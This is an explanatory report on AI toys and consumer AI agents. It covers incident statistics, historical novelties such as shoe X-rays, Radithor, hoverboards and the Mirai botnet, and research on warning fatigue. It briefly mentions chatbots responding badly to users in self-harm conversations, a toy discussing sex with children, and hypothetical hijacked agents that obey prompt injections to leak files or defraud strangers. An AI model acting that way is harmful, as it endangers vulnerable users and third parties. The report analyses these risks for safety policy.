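### Why a rising count can't show falling standards

A raw incident count mixes use, harm and reporting. If *U* is the number of products in use, *h* is the number of harmful events per product in a year and *r* is the share of those events that reach the database, then the count is

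*N* = *U* × *h* × *r*

Suppose recorded incidents rise by half while the number of products in use, *U*, triples. If the share of incidents that get recorded stays the same, the rate of harm per product has halved (1.5 / 3 = 0.5). Without *U*, the denominator, the same rise could equally mean that products had become more dangerous. In this invented example, three different years each have 30 recorded incidents, up from 20 the year before.

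| | Products in use | Harmful events per 1,000 products | Share recorded | Incidents recorded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First year | 1 million | 1 | 2% | 20 |
| Next year, if products are safer | 3 million | 0.5 | 2% | 30 |
| Next year, if people report more | 1 million | 1 | 3% | 30 |
| Next year, if products are more dangerous | 1 million | 1.5 | 2% | 30 |

The share of incidents that gets recorded is unlikely to stay the same for long. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps that must happen before an incident appears in a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, realise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone else. Whoever runs the database then has to find the report and decide that it fits the definition of an incident. If half of the incidents that reached each step got past it, fewer than 2% would be recorded.

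Publicity makes an incident more likely to be recorded. A parent who has read about Kumma is more likely to film a toy saying something strange, and a journalist is more likely to write about it. Recorded incidents could therefore rise after a scandal even if toy makers had improved their products in response. If editors later lost interest in such stories, the count could fall even though the toys were no better.

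Mengesha and colleagues show how hard it is to estimate the missing numbers. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

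The estimate of that drop relies largely on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI published how often its models responded badly to difficult conversations about self-harm, and the researchers applied those rates to every chatbot, including companion apps that may be worse. Using rough guesses about how far off their estimates might be, they calculated a 59% chance that use had grown while chatbots became safer per conversation, and a 10% chance that both use and danger had grown. Otherwise the trend was too unclear to classify.

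Even a perfect measure of harm per product wouldn't show how carefully companies test. A toy maker's products might become safer even if it halved its testing, because its supplier released a much better model that year. A careful company could see more failures because its agent has moved from writing poems to booking flights.

### What data would answer the question

Better incident reports would solve part of the problem. Jiao and colleagues want companies to report incidents involving children, with standard details such as the child's age group, where the AI was in use and whether the child was using it. To calculate incident rates from these reports, regulators would also need to know how many of each product people had bought and were still using.

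Existing incident-reporting laws mostly don't cover toys and gadgets. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The Californian and New York laws cover only a few developers of the most advanced models. Public reporting might prevent some harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

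Investigating incidents that involve AI agents requires more detailed records. If an agent emails a private file to a stranger, an outsider can't tell whether the agent misunderstood its owner or obeyed a prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep logs of what the agent did, documents about how the system works and information about the tools the agent used. Investigators could then ask for them. The logs may contain people's emails and browsing, so companies couldn't simply publish them.

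The most direct evidence would be companies' testing records for comparable products in different years, including the hours spent, the faults found and whether anyone delayed the launch. News reports seldom include these details. Popchanovska and colleagues note that engineering fixes, extra testing and changes in monitoring usually stay inside the company, while lawsuits and public statements reach the press.

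Outsiders could learn a lot without the companies' help by giving the same test every year to a random selection of AI products, both useful and trivial. They would have to keep the questions secret so that companies couldn't prepare for them. They would also need much larger samples than PIRG, which tested four toys in 2025 and seven in 2026. If half of all AI toys failed one year and a quarter failed the next, testers would need about 60 toys each year for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

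## What happened when earlier new technologies were sold as consumer novelties?

AI toys and consumer agents are too new for anyone to know how safe they will prove to be, but older novelties have longer records. Companies have put X-rays, radium, lithium batteries and internet connections into everyday products, often with little benefit to the buyer. In these cases, we know who was aware of the danger, who got hurt and how long it took to introduce safety rules.

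### X-rays in the shoe shop

In 1920 Jacob Lowe, a Boston doctor, showed shoe retailers a machine that X-rayed feet inside shoes. The customer put both feet into an opening near the bottom of a wooden cabinet, and the customer, a parent and the salesperson could each look through a viewing port at the bones and the outline of the shoe. Lowe's machine cost $900, a lot for a shoe shop, but by the early 1950s there were about 10,000 in the United States, 3,000 in Britain and 1,000 in Canada, according to ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*.

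Shoe-fitting X-ray machines gave customers very little benefit, since walking around the shop also shows whether a shoe pinches. At least one survey found that salesmen saw the machine as a sales gimmick. One manufacturer instructed shops to point it towards the ladies' and children's departments, which sold the most.

The danger was already known, as X-ray workers had been getting burns and cancers since around 1900. The customer's feet were almost on top of the X-ray tube, with a millimetre of aluminium in between. But the first American safety standard for the machines came only in 1946, and it was voluntary. It limited the feet to 2 roentgens (a unit of X-ray exposure) in five seconds, and children to 12 such exposures a year.

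Many shops ignored the standard. Surveys in the late 1940s found that more than 60% of inspected machines exceeded the limit. In 1949, one researcher measured machines that emitted between 0.5 and 5.8 roentgens a second. Even the weakest was over the limit, and the strongest gave more than 14 times the permitted dose.

ORAU found no reported injuries to customers from shoe-fitting fluoroscopes. That is only mildly reassuring, because few people would connect a cancer to a shoe shop they had visited decades earlier. Staff had more obvious injuries. A saleswoman who used the machine 10 to 20 times a day for ten years developed dermatitis on her hands, and a shoe model lost a leg after a severe radiation burn.

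In 1948, 28 years after Lowe's demonstration, New York adopted limits like those in the standard. As more states and cities followed, manufacturers worried about having to meet different rules in each place. They asked an association of government health specialists for uniform guidance, got it in 1950, and advertised that their machines complied. In 1957, Pennsylvania became the first jurisdiction to ban the machines. They had largely disappeared from American shops by 1960, partly because of pressure from insurers, but a few were still running in Britain and Canada in 1970.

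### A tonic that really did contain radium

William Bailey began selling Radithor, a radium water, around 1925, after going to prison for taking orders for cars he couldn't build. A $1 bottle held half an ounce of water with at least one microcurie each of radium-226 and radium-228. Bailey promised it was "harmless in every respect" and sold more than 400,000 bottles, according to ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)*.

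Eben Byers, a rich Pittsburgh steelmaker, started drinking the radium tonic Radithor in December 1927 after he injured his arm. He felt invigorated, gave cases of it to colleagues and fed it to his racehorses. He averaged three bottles a day for two years, or about 2,200 bottles, and stopped in 1930 when his teeth began to fall out. He died in 1932, after surgeons had removed most of his jaw.

Doctors already knew enough about radium to warn Byers. Young women who painted watch dials with it were dying in the 1920s, and Time magazine was covering their illness by June 1928, when Byers had been drinking Radithor for about six months. An X-ray specialist who had examined several of the women later recognised the same symptoms in Byers.

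Bailey offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove that a bottle of Radithor contained less radioactive material than he claimed, and nobody ever did. Byers would have been much better off if the bottles he drank had contained less of it.

American drug law had a similar gap. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mostly covered impure and mislabelled products, and its loopholes let many radium companies operate freely, according to *Substance of the sun*, a history of radium medicines in America. In December 1931, about six years after Radithor went on sale, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Bailey to stop calling it harmless and making various medical claims for it. His company seems to have closed by then. The order covered his claims, not the radium itself, and in the early 1930s he ran three more companies that sold radioactive products.

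Byers's death didn't convince everyone to stop drinking radium-treated water. New York's mayor, Jimmy Walker, was drinking water treated with radium gas three times a day, and he told reporters that week, "I won't stop using it."

### Did the novelties weaken radiation safety?

Doctors seem to have become more careful with radiation while tonics and shoe machines were popular, which is the opposite of what we would expect if trivial uses of a technology eroded safety norms. *Substance of the sun* describes physicians gradually narrowing their use of radium to cancer, although sales of radium tonics peaked in the 1920s. Radiologists set up an international committee on protection from X-rays and radium in 1928, when shoe machines were well established. In 1941 an American committee limited the radium in a worker's body to 0.1 micrograms, whereas the autopsy on Byers had found 36 micrograms,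 according to Time.

The Radithor affair may even have improved safety rules. *The Great Radium Scandal* (Macklis, 1993) credits it with helping to bring in modern regulation of radioactive materials. Byers was a former national amateur golf champion, so his death attracted attention that factory workers had struggled to get. But the dial painters' deaths had already shown that swallowed radium kills, and they would probably have led to limits without him. The Food and Drug Administration also campaigned for a stronger law by displaying Radithor among the dangerous products it couldn't ban. Congress passed one in 1938, after an untested liquid medicine killed about 100 people, so radium played only a small part in its passage.

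Duffin and Hayter (2000), in *Baring the Sole*, found that the public went from trusting shoe-fitting X-ray machines to fearing them as attitudes to radiation in general changed. The atomic bomb presumably did more to change those attitudes than the machines did.

Both novelties show that good safety norms can fail to spread. Shoe salesmen were still putting their hands into the X-ray beam decades after radiologists had learned not to. Neither novelty is evidence that norms got worse in hospitals or factories.

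### Hoverboards and an eight-month correction

Hoverboards, the two-wheeled boards that riders steer by leaning, became a craze in 2015. They cost between $350 and $900 and were mostly for fun. Engineers knew that lithium-ion batteries could catch fire, and transport rules already required tests of the batteries themselves. But no American safety standard covered a hoverboard's battery, charger and motor as one system, and many sellers were small importers.

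The CPSC received reports of 52 hoverboard fires between December 1, 2015 and February 17, 2016. The fires destroyed two homes and a car. By then the testing company UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, had drafted an electrical safety standard called UL 2272.

The standard, UL 2272, was voluntary, but the agency gave it force without a new law or regulation. Its acting head of compliance wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers that staff would consider any hoverboard that didn't meet the standard defective (Howell, 2016). The agency might seize such boards at the border or seek a recall. The letter came about eight months after the first of the boards that were later recalled went on sale.

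Manufacturers needed longer to comply. In May 2016, Ninebot became the first to get the new certification, according to Fox News. That July, ten firms recalled about 501,000 hoverboards after at least 99 reports of batteries overheating, smoking, catching fire or exploding (CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016)).

The fires became less frequent but didn't stop. In a follow-up letter, Kaye (2018) counted 283 fires and overheating incidents up to early February 2018. That is about 20 a month before Howell's letter and about 10 a month afterwards. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many boards people were riding in each period, and the later count may include milder incidents. The incidents overwhelmingly involved boards that didn't meet the standard. One of those boards, left charging in a Pennsylvania house in March 2017,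 apparently started a fire that killed two children.

A recall also helps only while there is a company to honour it. Hoverboard LLC recalled about 70,000 boards in 2016 and promised to replace them. The company has since gone out of business, and CPSC's notice, *Hoverboard LLC Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard* (2016), now lists no remedy.

Falls hurt far more people than fires did. By July 2016 the agency estimated that falls had caused about 7,200 emergency room visits in under a year. UL 2272 is an electrical standard, so it didn't address them. Fires probably get a faster response than falls because they are more frightening and riders tend to blame themselves for falling off.

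Still, hoverboards led to a useful safety norm. The 2016 letter described UL 2272 as a standard for self-balancing scooters. By the end of that year, the standard's title had changed to cover "personal e-mobility devices", which also include more practical machines such as electric scooters people ride to work.

### Default passwords and the Mirai botnet

Cheap internet-connected devices took much longer to improve. Many cameras, routers and video recorders left the factory with the same username and password on every unit, so anyone who knew the password for one could log in to thousands.

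Security researchers saw the problem early. In *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices* (2010), Cui and Stolfo scanned much of the internet and tried only well-known factory passwords. They got into 540,435 devices, almost 14% of those they targeted. Of about 102,000 open devices they tracked for four months, more than 96% were still open at the end. Softpedia's *Six Million Vulnerable Embedded Network Devices Connected to the Internet* reported the Columbia researchers' warning that someone could build a large botnet, a network of hijacked machines, from such devices alone. The American government published its own warning, CISA's *Risks of Default Passwords on the Internet*, in 2013.

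In August 2016 someone released the Mirai malware, which did almost exactly what the researchers had feared. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) explains how it spread. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If a pair worked, the infected device sent the details to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then started looking for others while it waited for orders to attack.

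Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at around 600,000 in late November. Its operators used the devices for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks in five months.

One attack hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits a second. Another, in October 2016, disrupted Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and left many people unable to reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter. The attacker was probably targeting gaming servers and disrupted the other sites by accident.

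The people who had bought the devices suffered very little. When Mirai attacked Krebs, about 41% of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while half of its victims over the following months were in the United States. A camera could take part in an attack and still work for its owner, who therefore had no reason to complain or to pay more for a secure one, and the manufacturer had little reason to make one. Untested AI toys present the same economic problem, except that almost all the harm from Mirai fell on strangers.

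The insecure connected devices were not all low-value products. Routers are extremely useful, and people buy security cameras to be safer. Some of the manufacturers were also well known. Antonakakis and colleagues could identify only about a third of the device records they collected, but Huawei, ZTE and Cisco were among the manufacturers with the most infected devices. These companies could have spread the cost of a better password system over millions of units.

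After two decades of attacks, makers of computers and phones had learned to install updates automatically and close unnecessary connections. Most makers of cheap connected devices didn't adopt these practices, which Antonakakis and colleagues call a "reversal" of earlier security trends. Millions of badly protected cameras could make the average device online less secure even if no company lowered its own standards.

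### Two hacked toys

Connected toys had similar faults at about the same time. My Friend Cayla was a doll that used a Bluetooth link and a phone app to answer children's questions. In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council reported that Cayla failed basic tests of security and privacy, according to BEUC's *German regulator bans spying doll Cayla* (2017).

Germany banned the doll two months later. Bundesnetzagentur (2017), the German telecommunications regulator, explained that anyone nearby might be able to listen through a toy with a poorly protected connection. It could act quickly because German law already prohibited listening devices disguised as other objects. The doll was still on sale in the United States, and in *German Agency Tells Parents to Destroy "My Friend Cayla" Dolls* (2017), EPIC criticized the Federal Trade Commission for failing to act on a complaint about it. Even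 in Germany, parents who had bought the doll were supposed to destroy it and had little chance of compensation.

CloudPets were stuffed animals that let families exchange voice messages with a child. Their maker, Spiral Toys, left its customer database open to the internet. CNN (2017) reported that the security researcher Troy Hunt found more than 820,000 accounts and 2.2 million recordings exposed. Outsiders copied the data, and the company received three ransom demands, according to Have I Been Pwned's *CloudPets Data Breach*. Researchers and journalists had been trying to warn Spiral Toys since late 2016 but got no answer (CyberScoop's *Internet-connected teddy bear company hacked; 2 million parent-child voice messages held ransom*).

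### Fourteen years to ban a bad password

Britain tried a voluntary code for connected devices in 2018, but it had little effect, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure*. California required better passwords from 2020. Britain's law took effect on April 29, 2024, more than seven years after Mirai and about 14 years after Cui and Stolfo's scan.

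The British rules ban universal default passwords and easily guessed ones. Manufacturers must also publish how to report a security problem and the minimum period they will provide security updates for. They must supply a statement that the product complies, and importers and shops have duties too, according to *Regulations*, the government's guidance to businesses. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will go further from December 2027.

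The password ban would have blocked Mirai's original method, but not the version that got into home routers in November 2016, which used a software flaw instead of a password. Deutsche Telekom fixed its affected routers quickly because it could update them automatically. The British rules set no minimum period for updates, so a manufacturer can comply by promising a short one.

Devices also stay in use for years after a rule changes, and attackers have kept finding new ways to break into them. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a newly observed botnet built on Mirai's framework. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) reports that another botnet, Aisuru, used more than 500,000 hijacked devices and accounted for about a third of attack traffic on the network of Arelion, a large internet carrier. The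 largest attack Arelion recorded was about ten times as big as the one on Krebs.

### Does easy money make products less safe?

Investors have invested heavily in AI, raising the worry that financial bubbles make companies careless. Companies that can raise money easily may hurry to expand before it runs out, and investors may reward growth more than caution. Two earlier booms could test this idea, but the evidence from both is thin.

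During the railway mania of the mid-1840s, Parliament approved thousands of miles of new British lines. The best-known engineering failure of those years was the Dee Bridge in Chester, which collapsed under a train in May 1847, killing five people. Misplaced confidence from past success explains the collapse at least as well as the boom's easy money does. The designer, Robert Stephenson, was one of the most respected engineers in the country, and he had relied on a type of iron girder that had worked on shorter bridges. A government inspector had passed the bridge, and Parliament had approved the railway in 1844, before the mania peaked.

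A few famous accidents are weak evidence on their own that the boom lowered safety. To show that it did, historians would need to compare accidents per mile travelled on lines financed during the mania with those on older lines, adjusting for differences in how busy the lines were.

The dot-com boom is just as hard to interpret. Computer worms such as Code Red and Nimda spread in 2001, after share prices had crashed, and exploited software from Microsoft, which was very profitable and didn't depend on speculative investors. Microsoft made security a company-wide priority in January 2002. The industry may have rushed during the boom and become careful once it ended, but the worms and the growing number of computers online also gave Microsoft good reasons to change. Insecure software was also common long before the boom.

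### Toasters and microwave ovens

For some new technologies, safety work began soon after they entered the home. Early electrical wiring and appliances caused fires, and fire insurers had to pay for the damage. In 1894, with the insurers' support, the electrical engineer William Merrill opened the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested products and wrote standards, and shops and local inspectors could simply look for its approval mark.

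The insurers had a good reason to pay for this, since they had to cover the damage when a toaster started a house fire. They also saw claims from thousands of homes, so they could spot a dangerous product sooner than any single family could. It is hard to say how many fires the laboratory prevented, because wiring, building rules and fire services were improving at the same time. But the system has lasted more than a century, mostly without a law requiring manufacturers to use it.

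Microwave ovens are an even better example of regulating early. The first popular countertop model for American homes came out in 1967. The same year, General Electric found that some of its colour televisions gave off too many X-rays. Congress responded in 1968 with a law on radiation from electronic products in general. Under that law, the government limited how much radiation a microwave oven could leak, both when new and after years of use, and required safety switches to stop the oven when the door opened. The rule applied to ovens made from October 1971, when very few households had a microwave.

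The law prompted by a fault in televisions also helped to protect people who bought ovens. Congress had written it to cover a type of hazard, so regulators didn't have to wait for each new product to hurt someone. The limit was also simple to enforce because a leak is easy to measure with a meter, while a conversation with a chatbot is much harder to measure.

In 1973 the publisher of Consumer Reports still wouldn't recommend any microwave oven, because it wasn't convinced that any was completely safe. Manufacturers therefore had a commercial reason as well as a legal one to keep radiation leaks low.

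### The trouble with studying disasters

Disasters are easier to find than safe products because people rarely write histories of products that caused no harm. This can make a cause of disaster look far more important than it is.

A historian who looks only at products that caused disasters can't tell whether light testing made disasters more likely, because that also depends on how many lightly tested and well-tested products companies launched. Suppose the historian finds 12 such products, 10 of which companies had tested lightly. If companies had launched 1,000 lightly tested products and 200 well-tested ones, the failure rate would be 1% in both groups, and testing would have made no difference. If they had launched 100 of each, the rates would be 10% and 2%, and testing would have mattered a lot.

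Adding a few successes helps only a little, since people choose those for having gone well. Nobody has a full list of the novelties companies sold over the past century and how much testing each one received, so the cases can show how a correction happens but not how often new technologies go wrong.

### What separates fast correction from slow

| Product | What the buyer gained | Check before sale | Main harm | Rule and how long it took |
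|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray shoe machines | Very little | None required at first | Burns to staff; unknown effects on customers | State limits after 28 years, first ban after 37 |
| Radithor | Nothing | Seller's guarantee of its radium content | Radium poisoning of buyers | Order against false claims after about 6 years |
| Hoverboards | Fun | Battery transport tests only | House fires and falls | Voluntary standard, enforced after about 8 months |
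| Connected cameras and routers | Often a lot | No general security test | Attacks on other people's websites | British law about 14 years after the 2010 scan |
| Cayla doll | Some play value | No effective security check | Risk of eavesdropping on children | German ban 2 months after Norwegian tests |
| Household electrical goods | A lot | Insurers' laboratory from 1894 | Fires | Mostly voluntary standards |
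| Microwave ovens | A lot | Manufacturer, against a legal limit | Little known | Radiation limit after about 4 years |

Hoverboards met nearly all the conditions that make a quick correction likely. Fires were obvious and fairly easy to trace to the board. The agency could find importers and large retailers, even if some small sellers vanished. The victims were mostly the buyers and their families, who had good reason to complain.

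Radithor's harm took years to appear, although its buyers were the victims and everyone knew who sold it. Harm to customers from shoe-fitting X-ray machines was also slow to appear, and too few staff were injured to cause a scandal. Mirai's victims noticed the attacks immediately, but they had never bought the cameras. They would have had to trace hundreds of thousands of devices to dozens of manufacturers in different countries to find who was responsible.

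The Cayla doll is a partial exception, because Germany acted without evidence that a stranger had harmed a child through it. Testers had exposed the danger, and an existing law covered it. Good testing by outsiders can therefore lead to action even when harm is hard to see, as long as some authority has the power to respond.

A handful of cases can't prove that these factors decide the outcome. The CPSC didn't exist until the 1970s, so shoe shop customers in 1930 had no such agency to complain to. Some hazards are also easier to fix than others. Still, low value doesn't seem to be the main difference between these cases, since hoverboards improved much faster than routers.

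In each of the four main failures, either the product reached buyers before anybody had written a suitable standard, or its sellers ignored what another industry had already learned. None began with a company dropping a test it used to run. But a standard can stay missing for a long time if the harm falls on strangers. An AI toy that gives a child bad advice resembles a hoverboard, because parents can hear the problem and know what they bought. A hijacked AI agent could be more like a Mirai camera, because it might still book restaurants properly for its owner while it sends fraudulent emails to strangers.

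## Do trivial AI products wear out public attention to serious risks?

Governments are more likely to act on hidden dangers, such as a hijacked AI agent that defrauds strangers, if the public takes warnings seriously before seeing any damage. People may dismiss those warnings if years of news about foul-mouthed AI teddy bears have left them bored, numb or amused.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether trivial AI failures make people less concerned about serious ones. Researchers have studied similar effects with climate change, tornado warnings and computer security, and two political scientists have tested the reverse effect with AI.

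### Three ways it could happen

Worry about trivial AI products could crowd out worry about serious AI risks. Parents who are anxious about an AI toy may have little anxiety left for AI that could help someone build a weapon. But if so, any pressing worry, such as how to pay the rent, should have the same effect, and concern about AI catastrophes should return once the other worry passes.

People who have heard many warnings that came to nothing may ignore the next one, even if it is well founded. Because this fatigue comes from repetition, a single story about a bad AI product should do little to reduce public attention to serious risks, but the thirtieth could reduce it a lot.

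Trivialization depends on what people infer from a story. Someone who reads that an AI toy struggles to spell "apple" may decide that AI is too stupid to be dangerous. A single funny story might have this effect, but a grim story about the same toy probably wouldn't.

### Worry and attention during the pandemic

The idea of crowding out comes largely from the psychologist Elke Weber, who proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that as they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The idea seemed to fit the recession that began in 2008, when economic troubles appeared to displace concern about climate change.

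The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test, because it suddenly gave people in many countries a huge new worry. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked how much people in the United States, Italy and China paid attention to and worried about various threats. As COVID-19 took up more of people's attention and worry, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together. Sisco and colleagues, who included Weber, concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

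British data point the same way. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Their answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was didn't change significantly. On the fourth, they rated it slightly less serious for themselves and their families, by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. More people chose climate change (55%) than COVID-19 (33%) as the bigger threat to the world's future.

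Attention fell much further. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% during it. In the United States, people shared 80% less climate content on Facebook as the virus spread in spring 2020 (Spisak, State and colleagues, *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, 2022). Sharing briefly recovered during that autumn's wildfires.

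Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, nevertheless found support for Weber's original idea on Twitter. People tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. According to *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside* (2022), tweets about climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.3 million in 2021, and they expressed less fear and anger during COVID-19 surges.

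The fall in tweets is consistent with the surveys, since the number of tweets measures attention. The calmer tone is harder to reconcile with them, but the most worried people may have been tweeting about the virus instead. A follow-up study of nearly 24 million tweets, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), again found less fear during COVID-19 surges, but the link weakened in 2021 and again in 2022. It also acknowledges that surveys give more support to a limit on attention than to a limit on worry.

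A severe crisis may even make people more worried about other dangers. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about experiencing bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The survey captured only one point in time, so it can't show that the war caused the difference. Anxious people may have given high ratings both to the war's effect on their lives and to their worry about the weather.

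Results from other studies are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a small drop in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic, but a rise in several other European countries. They also cite an experiment in which Europeans were less supportive of climate policies after reading messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression. One worry may therefore crowd out another in some circumstances, but this doesn't seem to happen in general.

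An AI teddy bear that says rude things is a much smaller worry than a pandemic or a war. If pandemics and wars mostly did not reduce worry about climate change, AI toys are unlikely to use up people's capacity to worry about an AI catastrophe. They could more plausibly take up press and legislative attention, because newspapers have limited space and legislative committees have limited time for hearings. A law on dangerous AI could then stall even though most voters still favoured it.

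### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The best experiments on AI test the opposite fear, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read headlines about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers then asked participants what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how serious they would be.

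Participants who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently become less concerned about present harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

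These results don't show whether small failures reduce concern about catastrophe. A warning of extinction makes AI seem powerful, which might make its present harms more worrying too. A silly failure could make AI seem weak, so it needn't affect concern about catastrophe the way warnings of extinction affect concern about present harms.

One group read only about present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi don't discuss whether this changed the group's views on catastrophe. Their data are public, so another researcher could check. That analysis would still be an imperfect test of the claim about trivial products, because the harms the group read about, such as discrimination and misinformation, are serious.

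### Tornado warnings and the boy who cried wolf

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, usually because no tornado touches down in the area and time they cover. Forecasters have long feared that false alarms will lead people to stop taking shelter. To test this, researchers compare places by their false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used data from 1986 to 2004 to study the false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher, other things being equal. The study counted casualties but didn't observe whether people had ignored a warning.

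Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), asked people what they had done after recent tornado warnings. Their results imply that when a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and their odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

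The residents had little idea how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. Their ratings didn't predict how they responded. People may learn from experience without keeping count, or the counties may differ in some way that the researchers didn't measure. Trainor and colleagues urge considerable caution about their result.

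A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. In its survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people protected themselves, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, the average ratio in respondents' counties was about 88%, and for roughly 30% of respondents, every recent local warning had been false. The study therefore mostly compared people who had many false alarms with people who had even more.

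In a flood survey summarised by PreventionWeb, people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, though their impressions again had no significant relationship to the actual false alarm ratio.

This research applies poorly to AI toys because stories about misbehaving toys usually aren't false alarms. More than 80% of the people in Trainor and colleagues' survey understood a false alarm as a predicted event that didn't happen, whereas PIRG's report that the Kumma bear talked about sex described something that had happened. If the public tires of warnings about AI catastrophe, failed predictions of catastrophe seem a more likely cause than accurate stories about toys.

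Silly messages may do more harm when they come from the same source as serious ones. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* recounts that in 2021 subscribers to a Texas warning system received three alerts that the killer doll Chucky was on the loose. Anyone who received those alerts had a reason to doubt the next one from that system. Consumer groups issue most of the warnings about AI toys, while many of the best-known warnings about catastrophe come from scientists and AI companies, so a reader could be tired of one group and still listen to the other.

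### Security fatigue

Computer users see warnings far more often than people in tornado-prone areas do. In 2016 researchers at America's National Institute of Standards and Technology described "security fatigue", a weariness that can lead people to give up on protecting themselves online. They had interviewed 40 computer users, and more than half mentioned it without being asked. The interviews suggest it is common, but they can't measure how much it changes behaviour.

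In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published an analysis of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate, but only about a third of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and phishing. If people had become numb to warnings in general, they would probably have ignored them all at similar rates, so how a warning looks and what it is about seem to matter a great deal.

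People who monitor alarms at work can lose trust in them too. Designers often set these alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity so that nobody misses an emergency, which causes many false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites research in which frequent false alarms made operators slower and less likely to respond.

In each of these cases, people faced the same kind of warning repeatedly, like programmers who approve an agent's requests without reading them. Someone who ignores certificate warnings may still leave the building when the fire alarm rings. People tired of toy scandals will therefore probably ignore the next toy scandal before they ignore warnings about biological weapons. The public doesn't seem to have tired even of toy scandals, since California and New York passed their toy moratoria after a year of very similar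 stories.

### Does a silly failure make AI seem harmless?

Trivialization is the most intuitive of the three mechanisms, but it has the least direct evidence. To find it in news coverage, researchers would have to measure how often reporters treat AI failures as jokes and whether their readers then worry less. Jokes don't always reassure readers. Tangermann's headline about Amazon's toys compared them to Chucky, which is funny but could also frighten parents.

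*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is sometimes relevant here because its message test found that warnings of extinction performed badly. Two of its researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. In the test, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and chose the most and least compelling message in each set.

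Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger outside their own experience. We would expect the same result if silly products had made AI seem harmless, but these explanations are simpler and don't depend on people having heard of such products.

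The method also ranks messages only against each other, so one theme had to come last even if people found all six alarming. To detect trivialization, the researchers would have had to show some people a silly failure first and then see whether the warning about extinction did worse with them than with the others.

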